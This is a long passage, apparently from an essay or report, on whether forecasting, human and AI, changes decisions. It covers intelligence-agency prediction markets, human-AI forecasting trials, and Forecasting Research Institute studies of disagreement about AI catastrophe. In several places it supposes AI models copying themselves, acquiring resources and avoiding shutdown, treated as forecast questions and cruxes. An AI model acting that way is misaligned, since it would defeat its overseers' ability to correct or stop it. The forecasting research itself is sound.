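The $100 million is a rough estimate. Open Philanthropy's published awards to four forecasting organisations come to $31.2 million, and the rest would have to come from unpublished awards, other donors and investments in companies such as Manifold. Abramovitch made at least one error, writing that the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, had received millions of dollars for research and teaching. Its head replied that it had not, and that most of its income came from clients who wanted forecasts for their own decisions. Abramovitch promised to correct the post.

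Very little of the money went to AI forecasting, so the argument is mainly about human forecasting. It is also relevant to AI tools, because officials who ignore superforecasters may also ignore AI forecasts.

### Rosenberg's reply

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and co-founded it with Tetlock, replied in the comments on Abramovitch's post. He began by declaring his conflict of interest. His institute had won about $17.8 million from Open Philanthropy, and Abramovitch wanted such grants to end.

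Rosenberg wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards they need as their models become more capable, mainly for biological and cyber risks. It had also advised senior US national security decision-makers and informed research at US and UK agencies. It was in contact with the Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the UK's science and technology department. He said he couldn't share most of the details.

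One public case comes from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity. They predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and their answers suggested that progress on those benchmarks would not settle disagreements about AI's effects. Rosenberg said these results partly inspired Open Philanthropy to ask for better benchmarks, and that people had told the institute so.

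The funder's documents fit this account but don't prove it. *Open Phil releases RFPs on LLM Benchmarks and Forecasting* (Chan, 2023) announced two calls for proposals in November 2023. In the call for benchmarks, Open Philanthropy complained that almost no existing tests measured how far AI agents could get with the difficult, open-ended tasks found in most professions. It could have reached that view without the tournament. In the companion call, which is still on Coefficient Giving's website, Open Philanthropy gave the tournament as an example of the forecasting work it wanted to support.

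Even if Rosenberg is right, the clearest public example of a forecast changing a decision is a modest one. The funder already supported forecasting, and some of the money from the benchmark call went to more forecasting research, including a project at Rosenberg's institute.

Rosenberg said his own field's impact was far from what he had long hoped for. Typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and the institute had not yet identified whom decision-makers should trust instead. He thought forecasts worked best alongside detailed research reports, which often didn't exist. He also thought researchers still struggled to fit conditional forecasts to what decision-makers needed. He still expected more from the field over the next few years, partly because AI could make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper.

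### Influence, citation and benefit

Rosenberg also listed citations of the institute's work in the International AI Safety Report, in RAND reports and in major newspapers. A commenter objected that it isn't enough to say forecasts informed a policy, and that nobody had shown whether the effect was good or bad. Rosenberg agreed, and said the institute shows its confidential case studies to its funders and hopes to publish more of them.

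The objection is sound, because an official can cite a forecast to support a decision already made. Another commenter proposed counting only decisions that a forecast determined. That is probably too strict, since few pieces of advice settle an important decision alone. Abramovitch suggested a more practical test, estimating how much a decision was worth and how far the forecast moved it. Suppose an agency is choosing how to spend $100 million, the better plan would achieve 20% more, and a forecast raises the chance of choosing it by two percentage points. The forecast is then worth about $400,000. The institute's 2025 grants average $3.36 million a year, so it would need to influence eight or nine such decisions a year to cover them.

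A forecast can also change a decision for the worse. The head of the Swift Centre said it had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. Abramovitch answered that helping the companies was probably harmful, though he wasn't sure.

Confidentiality makes the lack of public successes hard to interpret. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that forecasts have changed an important decision. If half of such cases would become public, hearing of none lowers that chance to 33%. If one in ten would, it falls only to 47%. Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and look at the evidence, which seems reasonable. Independent reviewers could do the same for donors who can't see the case studies.

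Some participants thought it was too early to judge. A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, agreed that people were more enthusiastic about forecasting than the evidence justified, but he wanted to judge different kinds of work separately. He knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one, so he saw little value in small gains in precision. He was more hopeful about helping institutions adopt forecasting. When he investigated a grant for a forecasting practice at a security think tank, almost everyone he interviewed regarded the forecasts as nearly a by-product and valued having to ask clear questions and bring disagreements into the open.

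The clearest example of forecasts already changing a decision comes from Eva Vivalt, an economist involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, who uses forecasts of an experiment's result to decide how many people to recruit. If she expects an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, she needs about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If forecasters convince her that 0.2 is more likely, she needs about 390. The forecast keeps her from wasting money on a trial that is too small, but ministers rarely have a similar formula for turning a probability into a choice.

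Abramovitch thought that asking three clever people would usually be enough. Vivalt replied that this is itself forecasting, and that research has improved it. In her data, averaging a crowd's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by another 60%, leaving about 16% of the original. This is a strong defence of the research, but Abramovitch's main complaint was that better forecasts hadn't led to better decisions.

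### What governments did with accurate forecasts

The US intelligence agencies ran the longest test of that complaint. In 2010 they opened an internal prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points instead of money. From 2010 to 2015, their research agency, IARPA, also funded the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme, which gave rise to Tetlock's tournaments. Research teams in the programme competed to get the best forecasts from ordinary volunteers.

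Both produced good forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that the market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, and the tournament more accurate still. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained its volunteers to use past rates and avoid common biases, put them in teams, and gave more weight to those with the best records. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of it, has long advertised an advantage of about 30% over analysts with access to classified information. That figure comes from a comparison with the internal market, so part of the gap may reflect how the project combined its forecasts.

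The agencies hardly used the results. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but one person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts from polls like the tournament's in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the project's training material.

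The market closed because no organisation would take it over. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US government, ran it for a time and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA decided its job was to develop methods, not operate a mature system, and the funding ran out in 2020.

Britain started its own programme, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. According to The Economist's *How Spooks Are Turning to Superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), about 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. They used only public information. It is unconfirmed how accurate the forecasts were, whether they changed any minister's decision, and what has happened to the programme since.

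Local health authorities may have had more success using forecasts. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, by a forecaster active on several platforms, lists a few possible cases from the COVID-19 pandemic. The city government of El Paso, Texas, reportedly found Metaculus's predictions useful, and a Metaculus tournament supported decisions at the Virginia Department of Health. Forecasters also sent predictions to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the author wasn't sure they had any effect. A health department has a clear use for a forecast of infections when planning for the next month, whereas a report on a foreign government may not be tied to any particular decision.

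Others have urged the US government to try again. *Collaborative Intelligence*, by Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024), proposed a new crowd-forecasting programme under the Director of National Intelligence, run with a federally funded research centre. *Intelligence After Next*, by Stratman, Patel and Scannell and published by the non-profit MITRE, also recommends that the agencies adopt a crowd-forecasting platform. Both groups have some stake in these proposals, since Turan runs Metaculus and MITRE operates federally funded research centres.

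The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars. Turan and colleagues quote RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who reckoned that making forecasts of individual strategies one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions. Better forecasts would have been worth that much only if leaders had acted on them, and the internal market's history suggests that leaders might never have seen them.

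### Trials of people working with AI

Controlled trials can show whether consulting an AI system makes people's forecasts more accurate. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 participants six forecasting questions and randomly assigned each an AI assistant. One assistant was instructed to follow superforecasters' methods, and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. Participants with either of the stronger assistants were about a quarter more accurate than the control group.

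Surprisingly, bad advice helped almost as much as good advice, partly because of one unusual question. Without that question, the well-instructed assistant improved accuracy by about 40% and the badly instructed one by just under 30%. With only six questions, a single one can change the result a great deal. The participants also weren't officials, and people who start with a poor guess have more to gain from any capable assistant.

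An earlier and larger US government competition tested statistical models instead of chatbots. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2023), Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues describe how 1,085 people forecast 398 questions over eight months. A system that combined human and machine forecasts was more accurate than a comparison group without machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who could see the machine's predictions did better than those who saw only historical data.

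In a 2025 experiment reported in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, and the others consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than the discussion group's. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because it rests on one share on one date, and the optimists would have been more accurate if the price had risen enough. The increase in confidence is more worrying, since it doesn't depend on what the share price did.

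*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a trial in Kenya that measured the results of real decisions. The trial randomly gave 640 small-business owners either an AI adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had made no difference to business performance on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15% better with it, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. People may need good judgement to tell which advice to follow, in which case AI advice could help capable ministries most and weak ones least.

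Combining a person with an AI system can also lose some of the system's accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. People tended to improve the result when they were better than the AI and harm it when they were worse.

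That finding matters more now that the best AI systems are about as accurate as top human forecasters. Suppose a system correctly gives a treaty a 30% chance of failing, but an official believes 70% and settles on 50%. The official's expected Brier score is worse than the system's by (0.50 − 0.30)², or 0.04, which is twice the gap between GPT-4.5's score and the superforecasters' in October 2025. But an official who always accepts the system's answer can't catch its mistakes, so officials need to know which kinds of questions they forecast better than the system does.

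None of these trials tested whether AI forecasts helped governments make better decisions. Vivalt said she knew of no randomized trial of how forecasts affect organisations' decisions, and was planning one.

### Why officials didn't use the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the failure of the American programmes. They asked how to turn a forecasting experiment into a permanent programme and grouped the answers under five obstacles. Each interviewee could mention more than one.

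| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the tool, and no office is responsible for it |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers don't see how to act on a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Few people know the tool's record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Analysts have no time to try it |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust an unfamiliar method |

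These are the interviewees' opinions about the causes, and the researchers recruited most of them through earlier forecasting projects or their own academic contacts. But the interviewees had first-hand knowledge and ranged from regional analysts to ambassadors. If they are right, a funder who pays only for a simpler interface is working on one of the smallest obstacles.

The founder of Cultivate Labs, who has sold forecasting platforms since 2006, wrote that he and his colleagues had worked with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks, and that none had cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate. He said clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the results. He has reason to blame his customers, since he sells the software, but his account agrees with the interviews.

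### Barriers that AI could remove

AI removes the need for a crowd of forecasters, because a government can run an AI system for as long as it likes on one obscure question. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* describes important questions about AI and animal welfare that attracted only 25 to 45 forecasters each. The author suspected that many of them skimmed the question and slightly adjusted the existing forecast. Because platforms gave about equal credit for every question, the author spent months predicting on every Metaculus question due to resolve within 18 months instead of studying a few important ones, which would have been more useful.

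Forecasters in a crowd also keep their reasons to themselves. The same forecaster stopped explaining his predictions because he noticed that when he did, others moved towards them and he lost his advantage. Few of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed blamed a lack of transparency for the programmes' failure. But when asked what should accompany a forecast in a report, most wanted to know about the method, and some wanted the evidence or the forecasters' past record. An AI system can give reasons and sources with every answer, but officials would still have to check them, because a persuasive explanation may not describe how the model reached its forecast.

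Late forecasts should become much less of a problem, because an AI system can answer an official's follow-up questions during a meeting.

Because of secrecy, governments used to have to choose between a large crowd of forecasters and a secure one. Of the 18 interviewees who gave a view, nine wanted a future platform to be unclassified, three wanted it classified and six wanted both. An AI system doesn't need a crowd, so a ministry could run one on its own network and give it confidential documents, which Rosenberg said decision-makers especially want. Someone would still have to approve the model for that network, and outsiders couldn't check its track record there.

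AI can only partly help when forecasters are asked the wrong questions. One interviewee thought designers had made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful" because they chose questions that were easy to score. Another said most important choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. As in the earlier treaty example, a forecast is valuable only if it could change the choice. An AI system could search for questions whose answers might change it, but only if officials tell the system what they value and which options are open.

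Officials also want to know what their own choice would cause. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* proposes such forecasts when four conditions hold: one person or body decides, the system has the full context, the decision will come soon, and it is hard to reverse. The first two conditions avoid the problem prediction markets have with policies, because a choice reveals nothing new about the world to a system that already knows everything the decider knows. A foundation deciding on a grant can often meet these conditions, but a government negotiating a treaty usually can't, because its cabinet, its parliament and the other signatories all have a say.

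FutureSearch has tried its forecasts on proposals for AI safety projects. It asked whether a named outsider would, at some risk to themselves, take a public action that relied on the project's work by the end of 2028. For the campaign group ControlAI, that meant a member of a parliament signing its statement. FutureSearch accepts that such uptake isn't the same as impact, but it is better evidence than a citation because the outsider has something to lose.

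### Barriers that AI leaves in place

Making forecasts faster and cheaper doesn't make anyone responsible for using them. Several interviewees said that no agency had a duty to introduce new methods across the whole US intelligence community. Many thought that a single powerful supporter could fix this. If an under-secretary asked to see the forecast in every report, analysts would include it. But a programme that depends on one senior person may end when that person leaves.

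Formal rules last longer. Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement with them, and 60% said yes. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality. AI makes the rule easier to follow, since it could supply a forecast for almost any report, but it might also make it easier for analysts to comply without seriously considering the forecast.

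Forecasts can also threaten people's careers. One interviewee thought that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. Another thought that crowdsourcing undermined rank by counting a junior analyst's view as much as a senior one's. An AI forecaster might ease the first fear, because its errors wouldn't go on anyone's record. But it would give officials a new fear, because there would be written proof if they overruled the system and turned out to be wrong.

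The founder of Cultivate Labs watched senior leaders ignore very accurate forecasts of late product launches and overspent budgets, because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. His company now puts forecasts inside a small set of scenarios, which he thinks is closer to how senior people reason. He admitted this doesn't fully solve the problem.

He also wanted researchers to study pre-commitment, in which leaders agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. For example, before treaty talks begin, a cabinet could agree to insist on stricter inspections if the forecast chance of a refused inspection is above 40%. Ministers could still break the agreement, but they would have to explain why. They would also have to agree to trust the forecast before knowing whether it suited them, which an AI system cannot make them do.

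## Whether better forecasts could settle disputes about the AI transition

Even officials who trust a forecasting tool can use it to settle a dispute only if the dispute is about facts. Take a proposal to pause the training of the largest AI models for a year. People might disagree about it for four reasons:

- **Near-term facts.** They expect different things over the next few years, such as whether AI models will learn to copy themselves to other computers and avoid being shut down. Events will soon show who was right.
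- **Long-run facts.** They disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The question has an answer, but it will come too late to guide the decision.
- **Values.** They agree about the risk, but one cares more about future generations and the other about patients who would have to wait longer for new medicines.
- **Interests.** They agree about the risk and about what would be best for the world, but one of them owns shares in an AI company.

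Most disputes mix several of these. Forecasting tools work best on near-term facts, so whether the strategy's sixth condition holds depends on how much of the argument about AI is about such facts.

### Agreeing on the forecast but not on the pause

Suppose someone favours the pause if the probability of catastrophe is greater than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the loss from the delay and *L* is the loss the pause would avoid if a catastrophe were otherwise on its way. Anna puts *C* at 1 and *L* at 50, so her threshold is 2%. Ben also puts *C* at 1 but puts *L* at 5, so his threshold is 20%.

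| Forecast they both accept | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Against a pause | Against a pause |
| 10% | For a pause | Against a pause |
| 30% | For a pause | For a pause |

Anna and Ben would still disagree about the pause if they agreed on any forecast between 2% and 20%. Agreeing on a forecast can even start a dispute. If Anna had believed 1% and Ben 15%, both would have opposed the pause. If they then both accepted 10%, Anna would support it and Ben would still oppose it.

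Ben's high threshold could come from his values, for instance if he counts only people alive today, or from his interests. If he agreed with Anna that the loss was 50 but stood to lose 10 from the delay himself, his threshold would again be 20%. Compensating him for 9 of that 10 would lower his threshold to 2%, but it wouldn't change his mind about future generations.

Thresholds also depend partly on facts. The harm a pause would do depends on whether rival countries would use the time to catch up, and on how many useful products it would delay. If a good forecast convinced Ben that the pause would do half as much harm as he thought, his threshold would fall to 10%, and he would support the pause at an agreed 15% risk of catastrophe. Forecasts of the harm a policy would do may therefore settle more disputes than forecasts of catastrophe. They also resolve sooner, but they are conditional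 forecasts, and AI systems have so far been worse at those than at ordinary ones.

Parties can agree completely about the facts and still have conflicting interests. Suppose two companies agree that each one that races ahead gains 10 and adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe in which each would lose 120. The risk a company adds by racing gives it an expected loss of 6, so it gains 4 from racing, whatever the other does. If both race, each gains 10 and expects to lose 12, which is worse than if neither had raced. A better forecast can help them see this, but they need an enforceable agreement to avoid that outcome.

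### The tournament in which nobody moved

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the most direct tests of whether careful argument makes forecasts of AI risk converge. The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in four stages. The rules rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

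In the tournament described in *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe as the tournament defined it, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The paper reports that participants exchanged millions of words over several months, but their beliefs hardly converged. The two groups also disagreed about other threats, but they disagreed most about AI.

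*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon embarrass them. It notes that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That pattern fits the explanation, but it would also appear if those participants expected the danger to come later.

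Critics had simpler explanations. Astral Codex Ten argued that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months discussing it alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough for them to absorb it. One participant saw discussion decline as the tournament went on, and another didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

### A second attempt with more time

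The institute designed its next study partly to test these criticisms. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were worried about AI, and included AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended some of the worried participants.

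The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum and in about 35 moderated calls that paired a sceptic with a worried participant. Each had to summarize the other's views before they looked for cruxes together.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. From start to end, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%.

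Even this small change was probably due more to the news than to the discussions. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to take notice.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. In a survey afterwards, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. Some participants still thought their opponents had misunderstood them, and a summary can be accurate without showing deep understanding. But an AI tool that only explains each side's case to the other would mostly tell these people what they already knew.

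The definition of catastrophe doesn't explain much of the gap either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

### Why the best cruxes explained so little

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. The researchers turned the most promising into precise questions. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of existential catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated each person's forecast of catastrophe if the answer was no.

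Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of a nearly perfect crux. One person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused enormous economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They differ because the first thinks such growth has a 1% chance and the second thinks 44%, so they will almost agree by 2030, when they know whether it happened.

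The real participants were not like this. Their best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The study followed a typical pair on this question, under the false names Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap, in percentage points |
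|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22.2%. The expected gap after 2030 is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, only one point smaller than before. On the study's logarithmic measure, resolving the crux would remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement.

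If testers find the dangerous abilities, the gap between Yael and Blake grows in percentage points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake only slightly more. The expected convergence comes from the case where testers find nothing and Yael becomes a little less worried.

Good cruxes are hard to find for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster's current forecast is the average of the forecasts they would make after a yes and after a no, weighted by the chance of each. If two people give a crux the same probability, they should expect the gap between their forecasts to be the same on average after it resolves, provided that the more worried person stays the more worried one. A crux can be expected to narrow the gap in percentage points only if the two people already disagree about how likely it is. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term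 AI progress, so there was little near-term disagreement for events to settle.

Another limit is that someone with a very low risk forecast of 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, since a 10% chance of believing 1% already averages out to 0.1%.

Resolving several cruxes might reduce disagreement more than resolving one. If each independently removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, 14 of them would roughly halve it (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). But they probably aren't independent, because models that can copy themselves are also more likely to be able to write and release other AI systems. The study didn't cover how people would react to several surprises at once.

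### Questions that divide people further

Some of the most debated questions turned out not to be useful cruxes. The median person in each group wouldn't have changed their forecast on learning whether US economic growth would average 4% a year to 2030, or whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them. A government could therefore get excellent forecasts on both questions without bringing the two groups any closer to agreement.

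Other questions would make the dispute worse, because people would draw opposite conclusions even from a forecast they agreed on. Ten participants thought existential catastrophe would be more likely if world economic growth exceeded 15% in some year before 2070, eight thought it would be less likely, and four thought such growth would make no difference. Some took it as evidence that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of dangerous AI to come.

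Each side also trusted its own experts. The most informative near-term question for the worried group was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median worried participant would put the risk at 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question wouldn't change their estimates. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become much more worried.

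People will ask which side a new AI forecaster favours. A system with a superforecaster's record on ordinary questions might impress the sceptics, but the worried group could object that AI is too unusual for past rates to be a good guide. If worried researchers built the system, sceptics could give its forecasts no more weight than an alignment researcher's. The worried group did give some weight to superforecasters, so a good forecasting record may persuade people who disagree more than technical expertise does.

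### Disagreement about when, and about what counts as evidence

The two groups were much closer on some questions about the distant future. The table gives each group's median. "Severe harm" means that AI causes extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being.

| Forecast | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
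| Severe harm before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Severe harm at any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Much of the disagreement is about timing, although the medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole thousand years. Some sceptics argued that many important tasks would still need people even after AI could do most mental work, and that robots would lag behind software. The sceptics also put a 20.4% chance on people developing powerful AI by 2100 but not deploying it widely, compared with 4% for the worried group.

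Disagreements about timing still lead to serious disagreements about policy. Someone who expects the danger in the 2030s may think a one-year pause is urgent, while someone who expects it in the 2200s could be almost as pessimistic about the next thousand years and still see no use in a pause now. The dates can only be confirmed in the long run, but evidence that arrives before 2030, such as how quickly companies put robots to work, would help forecasters estimate them.

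Forecasting Research Institute researchers also found that the sceptics and the worried group disagreed about more than AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

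Sceptics also tended to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. With six independent steps, each with a 50% chance of going wrong, the probability of extinction is about 1.6% if extinction requires all six to go wrong, but about 98.4% if survival requires all six to go right. More accurate forecasts of the individual steps wouldn't show which assumption is correct.

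An AI system could help without forecasting the outcome. It could write out both argument structures, show how much the answer depends on the choice between them, and search for past cases where people used each kind of argument. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute want to know whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast better or worse. A funder could study this using questions that have already resolved.

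Even so, the results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that good arguments alone will produce agreement. The study was small, though, and recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so the wider public may be easier to persuade. It also ended before most of the AI progress that could have tested the participants' expectations.

### What events have shown since

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved. Overall, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

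One example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In 2022, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal there in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

If both groups were equally accurate on near-term questions, their scores give no reason to favour either group's view about 2100. It is more informative that both groups underestimated progress, which suggests that people should expect faster progress than either group did. But faster progress doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk of catastrophe. The sceptics already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100 and still thought catastrophe very unlikely.

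AI forecasting tools could also repeat human forecasters' underestimation of AI progress. Many of them start from past rates, and the Metaculus prompt described earlier tells the model to give extra weight to the status quo. That advice works well for elections and treaties but may not for questions about AI. Developers should therefore check a tool's record on AI progress separately and look for errors that consistently run in one direction, which a good average Brier score could hide.

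No one has confirmed whether the 22 participants' estimates of catastrophic risk have moved closer together since 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can better track such changes because it surveys experts repeatedly. To learn whether convergence would settle disputes, researchers would also need to ask about policies, including how high the risk would have to be before each person favoured a pause.

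Some people have found common ground without agreeing on the forecast. In late 2025, several people behind "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress, published a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who see AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually. They still disagreed about how soon AI might become capable enough to stop being a normal technology. But they agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that transparency and audits of AI companies are worthwhile, and that governments need to get better at tracking the industry.

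The threshold model explains how this is possible. An audit rule that costs a ten-thousandth of the loss it would avoid is worth having if the risk is above 0.01%. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% and the median worried participant's 20% are both above that threshold. One sceptic similarly argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". So people may not need to settle the forecast before adopting cheap precautions. The forecast matters more for a long pause, which is much more expensive.

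Forecasts can also help people who haven't taken a side. In his piece for Forethought, Finnveden wrote that his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover would more than halve if he thought people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. But suppose a minister would support a pause if the risk were above 5%. The two groups of careful people in the adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%, which would lead the minister to opposite decisions, and nobody can yet show the minister which group is well calibrated.

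### Agreeing on a method before seeing its answers

To make agreement easier, Finnveden proposed that rivals decide together how to build and test AI advisers before anyone knows what the advisers will conclude. He suggested that people would be more willing to support a powerful new method of finding the truth while they still expect it to confirm what they believe, and that they may oppose it once they learn that it contradicts them.

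Suppose each side in the dispute about a pause thinks there is an 80% chance that a proposed AI method will support its position. A favourable answer is worth +10 to a side and an unfavourable one −10. Each side expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so both would sign an agreement to use the method. If an early trial then shows a 90% chance that the method will favour a pause, the opponents of a pause expect to lose 8 and would no longer sign.

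The example also shows why the agreement may not last. The two sides can't both be right about their 80%. One of them will be disappointed, and it will keep its word only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than the 10 it loses by accepting the answer. Governments and companies could raise that penalty by signing publicly or by giving an independent body the final say on whether the method followed the agreed rules.

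Research on motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach, lends the idea some support. Rosenberg and colleagues cite this research as a possible explanation for the lack of convergence. A 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, which they cite, argued that people can usually reach the conclusion they want only if they can find reasons for it that seem sound. Agreeing on a test in advance removes some of those reasons, because it is harder to call a test unfair after helping to design it.

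But people who have agreed on a test can still disagree about what its result means. In the adversarial collaboration, some worried participants said they would be less worried if testers found that AI models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, because the finding would show that the tests worked in time. Others said they would be more worried, or that the two effects might cancel out. A question such as whether an AI will "resist being shut down" is even more open to interpretation. Someone who already fears AI may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a harmless case that only technically counts. An agreement on methods should therefore include each side's written forecast for each possible result.

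The study has already produced a set of such forecasts. If testers report the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe should rise from 0.10% to 1%. A funder could spend very little money to ask the same people again in 2031 and see whether they changed their minds as much as they had predicted.

Conversations with AI can change beliefs, at least on some subjects. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is a better result than the adversarial collaboration achieved with people, but the tasks are very different. A chatbot can answer a conspiracy theory with facts already on record, whereas no such record exists for what AI will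 do by 2100. A fall in belief also shows only that the system was persuasive, and on AI risk nobody can check whether it is persuading people of the truth.

To address the problem of trust, Finnveden suggests that organisations with different political loyalties could all inspect one central project. Alternatively, each could train its own AI system to seek the truth, and all of them could see whether the systems' answers converge. If a sceptic's system and a worried researcher's system both put the risk at 5%, that would be more convincing than either estimate alone. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if both systems started from the same general model or learned from the same texts, because they could then make the same mistake.

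The time for such an agreement may also be short, because anyone can already ask existing AI systems about AI risk and guess which side a stronger one would favour. Rivals could still agree on a procedure instead of a particular system. For example, they might agree to give weight to whichever system does best on a set of past questions about technology, using models with no information from after the cutoff date. Neither side would know the winner in advance. The test would show which system reasons well about questions with known answers, but both sides would still have to decide how far to trust it on the disputed question, which has no answer yet.

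## Whether the tools mostly help those who already have power

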